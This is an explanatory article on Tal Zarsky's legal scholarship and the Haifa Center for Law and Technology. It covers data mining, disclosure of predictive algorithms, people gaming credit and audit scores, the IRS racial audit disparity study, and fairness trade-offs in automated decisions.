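# Tal Zarsky and the Haifa Center for Law and Technology on Algorithmic Transparency and Data Mining

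## Who is Tal Zarsky, and what does the Haifa Center for Law and Technology do?

Tal Zarsky is a law professor at the University of Haifa in Israel and the dean of its law faculty. Since the early 2000s he has written about data mining, which means searching large datasets by computer for patterns that nobody specified in advance. He also writes about automated prediction, which uses such patterns to estimate what a particular person has done or will do. For example, a tax authority may use software to flag a taxpayer as likely to have underreported income, and a bank may use it to score a loan applicant.

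Zarsky studies how these predictions affect the people they concern, and what the law should require of those who make them. "Transparent Predictions" (2013) deals with disclosure, and "The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions" (2016) deals with efficiency and fairness. He returned to fairness in "Fair-Enough AI" (2025), written with the American law professor Jane Bambauer.

### The centre

The Haifa Center for Law and Technology, part of the University of Haifa's law faculty, describes itself as the first centre in Israel devoted to the connection between law and technology. Its stated aims are to promote research on technology law and intellectual property, and to encourage discussion among academics, businesses and policymakers so that scholarship informs legislation on new technologies. Its description gives no founding year. The University of Haifa names Niva Elkin-Koren, a scholar of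 copyright and digital governance who was dean of the faculty from 2009 to 2012, as the founding director. Tel Aviv University, where she now works, says she "co-founded" the centre. Eldar Haber, who writes on AI, cyber law and criminal law, is now a co-director.

Elkin-Koren was also the founding director of a sister institution, the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy. The University of Haifa's magazine reported that it began when Israel's National Cyber Bureau chose the university to lead a new research centre. The two centres work together and represent Israel in the European hub of an international network of internet research centres.

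Much of the older centre's activity is teaching. It offers a master's degree in law and technology, and its current courses include Zarsky's "Privacy and Big Data", which compares privacy law in the European Union, the United States and Israel. Students can also work in a legal clinic on law, technology and cyber issues such as privacy, platform liability, and AI and human rights. The clinic is also the first of its kind in Israel.

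The Haifa Center for Law and Technology is a law centre whose members write articles and books, teach, and work with policymakers. It is not a technical AI safety laboratory that trains models or runs experiments on how they behave. Zarsky's articles are his own scholarship, or joint work with his co-authors, and do not state the centre's positions.

The centre's *AI and Law* page shows recent work on a wide range of topics. Haber's book *The Rise of the AI Author* (2025) examines how AI affects accepted ideas of authorship and copyright. Michal Gal and Daniel Rubinfeld, in "Algorithms, AI, and Mergers" (2023), show how companies can use algorithms to coordinate their behaviour, and suggest how antitrust law should adapt. Orna Rabinovich-Einy, with Ethan Katsh and Talia Schwartz-Maor, considers how AI might help settle disputes online or stop them before they grow.

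The work closest to Zarsky's concerns comes from two of his Haifa colleagues. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators rely too heavily on explanation. Many AI systems are opaque, in that outsiders cannot understand how they reach a result. Engineers have built tools that explain results afterwards, but these explanations can mislead, and people who receive one may trust the system's advice without checking it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would put more weight on validation, meaning tests of whether a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They want these tests before and after release, with independent bodies examining high-risk systems. Under this approach, a hospital could use a diagnostic tool that nobody can explain, as long as it kept passing the tests.

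They sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A simple statistical model that manages a company's inventory can be both. A deep-learning system may be valid but opaque, in which case they would accept validation as the main safeguard, backed by legal liability for failures. If people can follow a system but nobody has fully tested it, it belongs in a regulatory sandbox, where developers can test it under supervision and with lighter rules. Systems that are both unreliable and opaque are the worst case, and sometimes the state should ban them.

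*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) had already made a similar case with an analogy to medicines. Patients take drugs whose workings nobody can explain, because trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective. The analogy is fair, but a trial shows how a drug does across many patients, and someone whom a bank has turned down wants to know about her own case. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel face this problem when they discuss a flawed credit-scoring system, and they concede that without explanations the people affected cannot find or challenge the source of the bias. They add that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable. They offer no test for when it is reasonable, and they leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

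### Zarsky's career

Zarsky studied law and psychology at the Hebrew University and completed a doctorate at Columbia in 2004 on data mining in the internet society. He then held fellowships at Yale and New York University. He is known as a privacy scholar, but his work covers other subjects too. He has written for years with Shmuel Becher about consumer contracts, including whether people read them online. He has also written with Ronen Perry about queues and lotteries in law, and with Haber about protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

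Data mining is a theme throughout the list. Zarsky's early articles concern companies that track their customers online. Around 2012 he turned to governments, and after that to automated decisions in general, covering disclosure, discrimination, gaming (people changing their behaviour to get a better score), and the European Union's data-protection law, which he criticised in "Incompatible" (2017). His 2025 articles, one with Bambauer on AI and one with Becher, continue two of these lines of work.

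### From a pattern to a person

*Mine Your Own Business!* (2003), which Zarsky wrote as a doctoral student, opens with a long technical introduction because he thought legal scholars often overlooked how the software worked. His main example is an insurance company that wants to know which policy to advertise to whom.

The company first assembles what it knows about each existing customer, including the application form, payment record, address, and perhaps some data from a broker. Software then looks for ways to divide the customers into clusters of similar people, without predefined groups and without using the type of policy each customer bought. Analysts then use the policy types to choose a division in which the members of each cluster mostly hold the same kind of policy. In Zarsky's example, they end up with seven clusters.

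So far the company has only described people it already knows. It makes a prediction when it considers a stranger. It uses the few facts it has about her to place her in one of the seven clusters, then assumes she is like the other people there in other ways too. If 80 of every 100 people in her cluster hold life insurance, the company sends her an advertisement for it, though she may be one of the other 20. An unwanted advertisement hardly matters, but if a bank uses the same reasoning to predict who will repay loans, it may refuse her a loan because she resembles people who defaulted.

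Most of the data behind that judgement came from other people. Even if she guarded her own information carefully, she could still give away enough for the company to classify her. Zarsky therefore distinguishes the customers already in the database from the strangers whose behaviour it helps to predict, because the two groups have different expectations of privacy and may need different remedies.

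Other mining software looks for rules of the form "if A and B, then C, with probability P". For example, a bank might discover that customers who stop making deposits often close their accounts a few months later. It could then start telephoning anyone who stops. Analysts rank such rules by support (how often the pattern appears in the whole database) and confidence (how often the rule holds in the cases where it applies). They get only rules that everybody already knew if they set the thresholds too high, and many far-fetched ones if they set them too low.

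### Which complaints about data mining hold up?

In the rest of *Mine Your Own Business!*, Zarsky invents nine people, each named after a colour and most with a grievance about their personal information, and asks how much data mining has to do with each problem. He often concludes that it has very little to do with it. Mr. Black loses his job because an employee of his insurer tells his employer about his heart attacks, which the insurer's employee could learn just by looking at his file. Mr. Blue pays a high premium because his insurer has mixed him up with a neighbour who takes Prozac. Data mining might even help him, since software that checks records against each other can catch such errors.

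In a harder case, Ms. Gray subscribes to a scuba magazine, reads about bungee jumping and travels to the Himalayas every year, so her insurer classes her as a risk-taker and charges her more. In fact, she is writing about the dangers of extreme sports and has a son in Tibet. The insurer has drawn a false conclusion from accurate information. Zarsky accepts that data mining will produce more cases like hers, but he calls the complaint weak because a human auditor with the same file could have made the same mistake. He sees "no convincing reason to suppose that decisions made by software are inferior".

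He makes a similar argument about race. Ms. Red belongs to a minority whose members pay more at an online shop. Critics feared that data mining would spread such discrimination, but Zarsky thought it might reduce it. A human analyst begins with a hypothesis, and a prejudiced analyst tests prejudiced ones. If one happens to hold up statistically, the company acts on it and nobody looks at the alternatives. Clustering software starts without a hypothesis. In a footnote, he admits that the clusters might still divide along racial lines and suggests excluding variables such as race from the analysis.

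This is the shakiest part of the article. Zarsky's other example of human bias is the security-camera operator who keeps the lens on minorities and so records more incidents involving them. Software that later mined those recordings would reproduce the operator's bias. Zarsky replies that computers can analyse everything, so nobody needs to narrow the collection, but that helps only where the data are complete. His argument also depends heavily on whom he compares the software with. It looks good next to a bigoted analyst, but might look less good next to a careful one, or next to an underwriter who telephoned Ms. Gray and asked about the Himalayas. Zarsky has no figures on how often insurers' software and staff misjudge people.

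Zarsky accepts two of the complaints he sorts through. He illustrates the first with Mr. Yellow, a philosophy student who never compares prices and pays with his parents' credit card. An online bookshop notices, charges him a little more for each book, and raises its prices further towards the end of the semester, when he needs books badly. Zarsky doesn't object to different prices as such, since merchants have always sized up their customers. He is troubled that the seller can estimate how much Mr. Yellow would pay, and when, while Mr. Yellow knows nothing comparable about the seller. The second complaint is that customers can't protect themselves by bargaining over their data, because they can't tell whether a piece of information is worthless or is the one that places them in a cluster.

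The other idea that has lasted is the "autonomy trap", a term Zarsky adapts from the privacy scholar Paul Schwartz. In his example, Mr. Orange buys a nicotine patch, and his online grocer infers that he is trying to quit smoking and sends him cigarette advertisements and a free pack. More generally, a company learns what someone is like, shows him material that suits its own purposes, watches how he responds and adjusts. What he asks for next already reflects what he has seen. Zarsky also imagines a meat-industry venture that identifies likely vegetarians and tries to keep them eating meat with coupons and well-timed advertisements. It sways only 50 in every 1,000, but because the process is automatic, even that is profitable. He worried more about the same technique being applied to political opinions. He also admitted that the argument was "somewhat far-fetched" and that it would be hard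 to persuade legislators without evidence of concrete harm.

That admission explains the article's odd conclusion, a plan for a public-opinion campaign. Zarsky expected people to get angry about Mr. Black and Mr. Blue, whose stories are simple, and to overlook Mr. Yellow and Mr. Orange. He wanted campaigners to talk only about price discrimination and autonomy, because the data-mining companies could easily rebut the weaker complaints and the campaign would then lose momentum.

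### Comparing governments' options

A decade later Zarsky applied the same habit of comparison to the state, this time as the subject of the article. After the attacks of September 2001, governments took a strong interest in data mining as a way to find terrorists. Rubinstein, Lee and Schwartz (2008) describe the most contested kind, in which officials search databases for patterns that they think indicate suspicious behaviour. Many reports and academic papers followed, and Zarsky's *Governmental Data Mining and its Alternatives* (2012) describes their general tone as one of fear and even awe. He thought they had left out a necessary step, which was to consider how a government that gave up data mining would still try to prevent attacks.

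Zarsky compares data mining with four main strategies for security and law enforcement that do without extensive mining, and with a fifth that uses some mining while trying to reduce the harm. At an airport, for example, officers without computer predictions must still decide whom to question. They could question everyone, choose at random or follow their instincts, and each option has its own drawbacks in time, privacy or fairness.

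He then compares the options under the law, treating each as a possible "search", the legal category that limits how far the state may intrude on people. He finds that data mining calls for the least scrutiny from courts. He also compares them politically, and here data mining may well be the option the public likes least. He explains the mismatch by arguing that data mining does not push risks and burdens onto weaker groups, as other measures can. When the state examines everybody's records, the majority bears its share of the burden, and Zarsky suggests that this may be why the majority objects.

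The suggestion is clever, and uncomfortable for civil libertarians, but it is a guess about motives. People might dislike government data mining for simpler reasons, such as its secrecy or the fear that the software will wrongly flag an innocent person (a false positive). The suggestion also assumes that data mining treats weaker groups no worse than others, but a pattern in travel or money transfers could single out a minority without mentioning it.

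Other scholars judged government programmes one at a time. Christopher Slobogin's *Government Data Mining and the Fourth Amendment* proposes a sliding scale for how much justification the state needs. It needs the most when it mines private data to investigate a particular person, and less when the records are anonymous or it is looking for an unknown culprit. This scale can rule a programme out, which a comparison cannot do by itself, since the best of several options may still be unacceptable. But it does not show when the measure that replaces a forbidden programme is worse. Slobogin also reports a study of what ordinary people think about data mining, which is the kind of evidence Zarsky's claim about the majority would need.

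## When does it help to disclose how a prediction is made?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns, so it uses software to score each return, and a high score makes an audit more likely. The IRS keeps the formula secret and won't tell taxpayers their scores. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, contrast this with credit scoring, where people can at least look up their scores.

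Zarsky's two main examples in *Transparent Predictions* are tax collection and law enforcement. Critics were already complaining that government prediction lacked transparency, but Zarsky found it unclear what they were asking for. Someone who wants to catch biased officials needs different disclosures from someone who wants to know why the IRS chose her return.

### What to disclose, and to whom

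Danaher (2014), in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, finds Zarsky's article sprawling but draws from it a clear, three-stage account of prediction. The IRS first collects, cleans and stores data about taxpayers. It then analyses the data for traits that tend to go with underreported income and scores each return. Finally, it uses the scores, and somebody has to decide how they affect the choice of audits. People make decisions at all three stages, including the middle one, where they choose how the software works.

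The IRS could disclose something different at each stage. For collection, it could list the records it draws on. For analysis, it could publish the source code, hoping that a few interested people would work out what the code does. Zarsky points out that it could also choose an interpretable model, so that ordinary people can understand how each prediction is made. For usage, it could explain what auditors do with the scores and report how often the scores are wrong, including how many honest taxpayers they flag.

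De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, adopts Zarsky's list of possible audiences for disclosure: another branch of government, an outside body such as an expert panel, the people affected, or the public at large. But de Laat thinks it futile to decide what to disclose separately for each stage of the process. Nobody can properly explain a profile of likely tax evaders without also explaining the data behind it, since skewed data produce a skewed profile. That is a fair point about what an investigator needs, but it works less well as an argument against telling different people different things, which de Laat ends up recommending. Oversight bodies would see everything, the people affected would get an explanation of their own case, and everyone else would see much less.

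### Four reasons for disclosure

The most familiar reason for disclosure is that it makes officials accountable for how efficient and fair their predictions are. Drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Zarsky explains that officials who know others are watching will avoid choices that would shame them, and that voters or customers can punish those who make bad choices anyway.

Danaher checks this mechanism against each stage. Taxpayers probably would care which of their records the IRS mines, because they want to avoid audits. They might also care how often it flags honest people, although Zarsky suspects that the rules for using scores are too technical to stir much anger. The mechanism looks weak at the analysis stage, because few voters can judge a model and shame may never affect the programmers who built it. It also works only if people feel threatened, so a shop that mines data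 to send out coupons may attract no attention however openly it does so. Public pressure can also make things worse, because officials who fear voters may pander to their prejudices.

An agency such as the IRS might also disclose its methods so that outside experts can help improve its predictive model. The experts would need to see the analysis itself, because they could do little with a list of data sources. In a second post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher warns that some people with the right skills would use what they learned to sabotage the model or evade it. Zarsky's answer is to show the analysis only to trusted experts. Danaher calls this banal and notes that Edward Snowden was presumably a trusted contractor too.

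Danaher also complains that these two reasons overlap, since both seem to aim at better results, and Zarsky doesn't separate fair procedures from fair outcomes. De Laat goes further and treats all of Zarsky's reasons as forms of accountability. But the two reasons lead to different policies, because an agency that wants to be accountable has to tell the public about its data and errors, while one that wants help can show its model to only a few experts.

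Privacy is a weaker reason for disclosure. The argument is that people should have some control over their personal information, so the state should tell them when it mines that information. This calls for disclosure at the collection stage to everyone affected, which for tax is nearly everyone. Danaher thinks the argument fails because notice without control does not protect privacy. A taxpayer who learns which records the IRS holds still can't make it stop using them. Zarsky also has doubts about privacy as control. People hand over their data more and more willingly, and he is wary of using the law to discourage them.

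Zarsky's remaining reason is respect for autonomy. If a prediction leads the state to act against somebody, she has a right to know why. Zarsky argues from the US Constitution's guarantee of due process and its limits on searches, while Danaher recasts the argument in terms of legitimacy, saying that people should be able to understand a procedure that coerces them. From a list of data sources, a taxpayer would learn what the IRS looked at but not why her return stood out, so she also needs to know how the IRS analyzed the data and used the score. She is the natural audience for this explanation, but Zarsky would consider making it public, because what one person learns tends to leak, and a partial or slanted version may do more harm than the full one.

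This reason depends heavily on interpretable models, and Danaher doubts that agencies will choose them, because the desire for accurate predictions pushes agencies towards models that nobody can follow. De Laat explains that anyone can trace a single decision tree from top to bottom, but engineers improve accuracy by training hundreds of trees on different samples of the data and combining their votes, so no single tree explains the result. He would give up some accuracy to keep models understandable. Zarsky's colleagues Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would accept an opaque model that passed enough tests. With their approach, the IRS might bother fewer honest taxpayers, but those it did bother would learn less about why.

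### What disclosure can damage

Zarsky also considers the case for secrecy, arguing that disclosure can undermine a policy, weaken the government's authority and spread stereotypes. De Laat illustrates the problem of stereotypes with traffic police who use race as a proxy, a measurable trait that stands in for the quality they care about. If such a rule becomes public, Black drivers have more reason to feel that the state is against them, and other people may conclude that something is wrong with Black drivers. De Laat's remedies are to remove sensitive traits from the model at some loss of accuracy, to correct for bias while building it, or to let only oversight bodies see it. Limiting disclosure to oversight bodies, however, also spares the police the public shame that makes disclosure useful.

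For the IRS, the main worry is that disclosure would undermine its audit policy. Zarsky takes an argument from the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt that if taxpayers learn the IRS concentrates its audits on people who meet certain criteria, everyone else will know that an audit is unlikely, and more of them will cheat. Judges have accepted the related argument that people who knew their scores could find ways to lower them.

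Zarsky builds his policy framework from these reasons and counterarguments. In a companion chapter, *Transparency in data mining* (2013), he splits the process into four segments, drops privacy from the list of reasons, and asks where the arguments for disclosure are strongest. Applied to the IRS, this approach would favour telling the public about data sources and error rates, showing the model to vetted experts, and giving audited taxpayers reasons they can follow. Zarsky does not expect disclosure to fix every problem, so he also calls for other kinds of regulation. Danaher's objection about privacy shows why they are needed, since if taxpayers ought to have control over their data, a law has to give it to them.

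### Gaming a credit score

Zarsky returned to the case for secrecy five years later in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), written with Jane Bambauer. Bambauer and Zarsky start from the fact that nobody can observe the quality a decision-maker cares about, which they call the key characteristic. A lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and has to estimate this from proxies such as her payment history. Gaming means changing one's behaviour to improve the estimate without changing the key characteristic. Someone whose insurer tracks her steps is gaming if she straps the step counter to her dog, but not if she takes up exercise because of the tracking, since exercise makes her healthier.

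Bambauer and Zarsky's credit-scoring case concerns new financial firms that collect location data from customers' phones and activity data from fitness trackers. An applicant who guesses that casino visits count against him can leave his phone at home when he goes to one, or ask a friend to carry it to a gym or an evening class. Bambauer and Zarsky call this altered conduct. The dog example comes closer to what they call altered input, feeding the model false information, though they admit the line between the two is blurry. Customers could also use obfuscation, organising to check in falsely at places with a bad reputation until the signal became useless. The last option is avoidance, which means staying out of the model's reach altogether, as smugglers do when they take roads without checkpoints.

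The lender can respond by keeping its model secret, changing it often, or adding more variables. It can gather enough data to tell a dog's gait from a person's, or require the customer to prove biometrically that she is the one wearing the tracker. It can also rely on things that are hard to change, such as education or postcode. One of these contests also improved the product. When Fitbit made its step counters more sensitive in response to cheats, they became better at ignoring accidental movements too.

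Secrecy is therefore only one of several defences against gaming, and some decision-makers manage without it. American police have to explain their grounds for most stops and searches, so drug couriers can learn what makes an officer suspicious. The police respond by patrolling bridges that couriers can't avoid and by using sniffer dogs. But the other defences have drawbacks. A more complicated model is harder to explain, and a model that relies on postcodes judges people by something they can't easily change. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that richer and better-educated people are usually better placed to game an algorithm. They decline to say how lawmakers should rank accuracy, autonomy, fairness between groups and efficiency when these conflict.

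### When can people really game an algorithm?

Cofone and Strandburg think that officials and companies use the threat of gaming as an excuse far too readily. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, set out four conditions. Unless all of them hold, a disclosure can't seriously increase the risk of harmful gaming:

- The proxies are loose enough to leave a gap between the score and what the decision-maker ought to be measuring.
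- The disclosure concerns features that people can change in ways that improve their chances.
- Making the change is worth the cost to them.
- The change improves the score without making the person more deserving of a good result or correcting a mistake about her.

Their earlier article explains why these conditions seldom hold together, using the example of parole software that predicts rearrest from a prisoner's past arrests, job history, gang ties and behaviour in prison. The parole board wants to know whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime, but settles for rearrest because it has data on that. Telling prisoners that the software predicts rearrest gives them nothing to exploit, because they can't change what it predicts, but it lets everyone else argue about whether rearrest is a sensible measure. Prisoners usually can't falsify the records, because other people keep them. They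 can change their behaviour, but some features, such as drug addiction, are very hard to change. And when a model combines many features in complicated ways, a prisoner would have to understand the combination and then change several things at once. A model that people can follow is easier to game, which is awkward for anyone who also wants interpretable models.

Tax fits the argument less well than parole. Taxpayers fill in much of the return themselves, so they can supply false inputs, though this is risky where an employer or a bank reports the same figure. Harcourt's cheats are a bigger problem because they don't need to change any feature. A man who learns that the IRS rarely audits people in his line of work can start hiding income. Strictly speaking, he isn't gaming the score, because he leaves the proxies alone and changes what the IRS is trying to detect. Cofone and Strandburg's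 conditions concern people who alter their features, so meeting those conditions doesn't show that disclosure is safe against him.

Whether to disclose how credit scores work is also disputed. Data scientist Eli Talbert, writing in The Regulatory Review (*When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, 2026), thinks credit scoring shows the danger of disclosure. Once people understood roughly how the scores worked, an industry grew up to raise them without making borrowers any more likely to repay. Talbert would withhold the detailed criteria from the people an algorithm judges when they have strong incentives to game it, can work out how inputs affect the result, and are judged by a measure that differs from the real goal. These conditions leave out how much effort gaming takes. If a borrower pays every bill on time for years just to raise her score, it's hard to say how she differs from a reliable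 borrower. Figures on how many bad loans follow from gamed scores would help settle the dispute.

Both sides would disclose far more to regulators and auditors than to the public. Cofone and Strandburg add that decision-makers can safely publish a model's error rates, because people can't use them to work out how to change a score. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, they would presume that the decision-maker should disclose more, unless it can show otherwise. They suspect that some agencies and companies cite the risk that people will game a model in order to hide poor work.

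### What outside researchers found in the audit data

The IRS has since had a test of this kind. To apply a presidential order on equity to the audit programme, economists at the US Treasury worked with a team from Stanford. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* reported in January 2023 that the team had analysed more than 148 million anonymised tax returns and about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014, when the overall audit rate was 0.54%. Tax returns don't record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that he or she identified as Black, and checked the method against voter registration records.

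*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* estimates that Black taxpayers are audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Tax Notes (2024) gives a similar figure, about three to five times, for Black taxpayers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

That credit is a large part of the explanation. NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* points out that public data had shown for years that the IRS audits households that claim the credit more than it audits other households. But this can't explain why Black claimants face more audits than other claimants. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit. When they selected the returns with the most unpaid tax, Black claimants did not face more audits. The gap tended to widen when they targeted wrongly claimed credits instead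 of all unpaid tax, or tried to limit the number of audits that find nothing. Much of the disparity therefore seems to come from what the IRS chose to look for, even though it never considered race.

Daniel Werfel, then the nominee to run the IRS, promised a report on racial disparities in audits within 60 days of taking office. The IRS later acknowledged the disparity and committed to re-examining the mechanisms behind it. Leahey, in *IRS Racial Audit Disparities Need Accountability to Be Resolved*, thought adjusting the algorithm was not enough. He wanted the agency to explain what had gone wrong and how taxpayers could be certain it had solved the problem.

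Publishing the formula would probably not have revealed the disparity. The formula doesn't mention race, and to discover its effects outsiders would have needed the tax returns, which the IRS can't publish without exposing everyone's finances. The researchers needed controlled access to the data. But access alone wasn't enough, because the IRS had held the same data all along. It had to answer for the disparity once the results were public, much as one would expect from Zarsky's argument about accountability.

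The IRS could also tell the public more about what it is trying to find. Whether to pursue wrongly claimed credits or the largest unpaid sums is a choice about values. Blank and Osofsky (2024) argue that the IRS makes such choices with few legal guidelines and little open dialogue with the public, and that antidiscrimination law doesn't restrain it in practice. By Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning, the IRS could safely disclose its target, since taxpayers can't change it. But Harcourt's worry still applies. If the IRS announced that it was mostly after wrongly claimed credits, people with large incomes and no credits to claim would conclude that they were less likely to be audited.

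The study also depended on the Treasury's willingness to take part. Talbert points to a more permanent arrangement at the US Census Bureau, whose research data centres let qualified researchers work with restricted data in secure conditions. Talbert would give regulators, auditors and researchers similar access to algorithms. Researchers could then check whether the audit gap had closed without waiting for the Treasury to ask them.

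## Are automated decisions less accurate or less fair than the alternatives?

Researchers with access to the data can find out how often a scoring system makes mistakes and whom they affect. That isn't enough to decide whether to keep the system, because a bank that stops using credit scores still has to decide who gets a loan, and its staff may make worse decisions.

In *The Trouble with Algorithmic Decisions* (2016), Zarsky reduces the complaints about algorithmic decision-making to two kinds, those about efficiency, meaning that the decisions are inaccurate, and those about fairness. Critics usually say that two attributes make these problems worse, opacity and automation (little or no human involvement in the individual case). Zarsky separates the problems from the attributes so that a policymaker can ask whether either attribute is relevant to a particular complaint.

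Zarsky's test case is credit scoring. The best-known American score comes from FICO, a company that uses a secret formula to turn a person's credit history into a number between 300 and 850. In his summary for the IEET, Danaher breaks the two kinds of complaint into more specific objections and gives Zarsky's reply to each.

### Bad data and bad guesses

One objection about accuracy is that the data may be wrong. Another is that human behaviour is hard to predict, so the software may draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. Danaher mentions a system that marked people down for seeking information about their own mortgages, which might equally be a sign of prudence.

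Zarsky finds both objections fairly weak. Accurate information from other sources may outweigh wrong information from one, though he accepts that only research can show how accurate a given system is. Even a flawed score may do better than an alternative such as a bank employee's impression of the applicant. Disclosure could help people correct mistakes, but many never use their existing right to check their credit data. Publishing more might also encourage people to game the system.

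The reply that errors cancel out works better for the bank than for the borrower. A lender with 10,000 customers can tolerate mistakes in both directions as long as its total losses are about what it expected, but a woman whose file contains a stranger's unpaid debt isn't helped by errors in other people's files. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three big American credit bureaus. They take this as a sign that the scoring is arbitrary. But 70% of the spread remained under VantageScore, a formula that all three bureaus share, so most of it probably comes from differences in their records.

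Automation has little to do with that problem, since a loan officer who read the three files might also reach three different conclusions. Opacity matters more, because a borrower who can't see how the formula treats an entry can't tell which mistakes are worth correcting.

### Who gains and who loses

A scoring system might also move money and opportunities from people who deserve them to people who don't. For example, a bank could use scores to design a loan that looks attractive to customers in difficulty but mostly benefits the bank. Banks were tempted to do this long before they had scoring software, but complicated and opaque scoring may make the temptation stronger. According to Danaher, disclosure would reduce the risk but probably not enough, so regulators would also have to examine the systems.

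Rich consumers may gain at the expense of others, because they can pay advisers to work out how an opaque score behaves. Zarsky doubts that disclosure would make this fairer, since people with advisers could also make the best use of whatever the company published. He thinks automation might help, because human decision-makers have biases that favour people who are already advantaged, and removing the humans could remove those biases.

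That depends on the data the software learns from. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) give the example of a university that trains a model on its past admissions decisions, including the biases in them.

The remaining worry is about protected groups, which the law protects from discrimination based on a trait such as race or sex. The remedy depends on the cause. If a formula uses race to make unfair decisions, the law should ban it. If the designers' own prejudices have shaped the system, outsiders need to examine how they built it. If a group does worse for reasons nobody understands, disclosure has to come with careful studies of the results, like the one of tax audits.

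Zarsky's view on using traits such as race and sex has become more complicated since 2003, when he suggested leaving race out of the data. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss a risk tool that must ignore a defendant's sex. If women reoffend less often than men with similar records, the tool will overstate women's risk, and judges will be less likely to release a woman than an equally dangerous man. Including each defendant's sex in the data could correct the error, but a developer who does this takes a serious legal risk under American discrimination law.

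### Small differences with large consequences

Two people with seemingly identical records may get different scores, and nobody can say why. The system may still be accurate on the whole, so Danaher treats this as a complaint about arbitrariness, not efficiency. Automation and opacity do contribute to this problem. Human lenders make arbitrary decisions too, but it is usually easier to find out what went wrong. Disclosure may not help much, because even experts may be unable to work out how the model reaches its scores. Still, a person whom the system treats badly once might benefit from it on nearly all other occasions.

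This is less consoling if every lender uses the same score. An applicant who makes a bad impression on one loan officer can try another bank, but if she has a bad FICO score, the next bank will see it too.

Machine-learning models often sort people into bins, and a trivial difference can put someone in another bin and change her result sharply. Bambauer, Zarsky and the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer wrote about this problem in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (2022), and Bambauer and Zarsky return to it in 2025. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, took action against a credit-card company that had cut customers' credit limits because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and billiard halls. People who play billiards may default more often, but without any theory of why, it seems disproportionate to treat a customer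 much worse than an otherwise identical one who doesn't play. Bambauer and Zarsky would have the developer test whether it can smooth out the jump in results without making the system worse in some other way. If it can't, they would usually tolerate the jump.

### Why autonomy is the hardest objection

People may also object to the procedure, whatever the result. The company may have collected their data without informed consent, or the system may be too complex for them to examine or take part in. Disclosure and procedural rights for the people affected could reduce some of this harm. But Danaher reports that Zarsky finds this objection the hardest to resolve, and quotes him saying that "these concerns are inescapable" once a decision relies on complex algorithmic analysis.

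Zarsky usually answers objections to automated decisions by comparing their results with those of the alternatives. But a loan applicant can accept that an automated score is more accurate than a loan officer and still object that nobody listened to her. She can't understand the decision because the process is opaque, and automation leaves her with nobody to argue with. Disclosure can't do much about the score's complexity, which is often what makes it accurate.

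Bambauer and Zarsky don't answer the objection either. They assume that automated judgement is legitimate in principle and say they will sidestep the debate about a right to a human decision. They add that people also give false explanations for their decisions. That is true, but an applicant can at least challenge a loan officer's bad explanation in person.

### A call for due process

Citron and Pasquale had already argued that the law regulates credit scores far too little. In their view, a score can bring about what it predicts. A borrower with a low score pays more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. Scores may also produce disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group from a rule that doesn't mention the group. If a model gives lower scores to people in low-paid service jobs, and most of those workers belong to minorities, it will hurt minorities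 without considering race. The insurer Allstate settled a lawsuit over its credit scoring of about five million Black and Hispanic customers. It paid millions of dollars and agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise its future models.

Citron and Pasquale base their remedy on due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it acts against them. They would give the FTC the datasets, the source code and the programmers' notes, so that its experts could test the models with hypothetical borrowers. An audit trail would record the inferences behind each score, and the borrower or a neutral expert could use it to challenge mistakes.

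Citron and Pasquale also want borrowers to be able to try out their choices in advance. Suppose a woman with a bill thirty days overdue could either pay it now with an expensive payday loan or work overtime and pay it in forty days. If software told her that waiting would lower her credit score by five points, she might wait, but if it would lower her score by a hundred, she might take the loan. They doubt that such openness would lead to much gaming, because a good credit history is hard to fake, though they concede that some indicators would lose their value.

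Zarsky (2014), in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, accepted that scoring seems full of problems of discrimination, but concluded that it "certainly should not be categorically abandoned", because scoring done properly might even help to fight discrimination. He thought the worries about people outside protected groups were relatively easy to resolve.

But Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to test scoring and to license its use in fields such as employment and insurance. They hadn't asked anyone to abandon it. Their disagreement with Zarsky is about what to presume in the meantime. Citron and Pasquale would make companies produce evidence before keeping their methods from the public, and say little about how fairly bank staff treated borrowers before scores existed. Zarsky's approach centers on comparing automated decisions with the human ones they replaced, but making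 that comparison would require the kind of access that Citron and Pasquale propose.

### Three tools for a court

*Fair-Enough AI* opens with a court that wants software to predict which defendants would be a danger to the public if released before trial. It has three tools to choose from:

- Tool A is fairly accurate overall but more likely to overstate the risk for Black defendants and for men.
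- Tool B spreads its errors evenly by race and sex but makes slightly more of them for everyone.
- Tool C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B, but it uses more sensitive personal data.

Bambauer and Zarsky complain that governments give the court no help with this choice. The European Union's AI Act and the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) both call for accuracy, privacy and protection against bias, but neither specifies which should take priority when they conflict. Bambauer and Zarsky call this abdication. Officials then criticise particular systems after the fact for falling short on one of these values.

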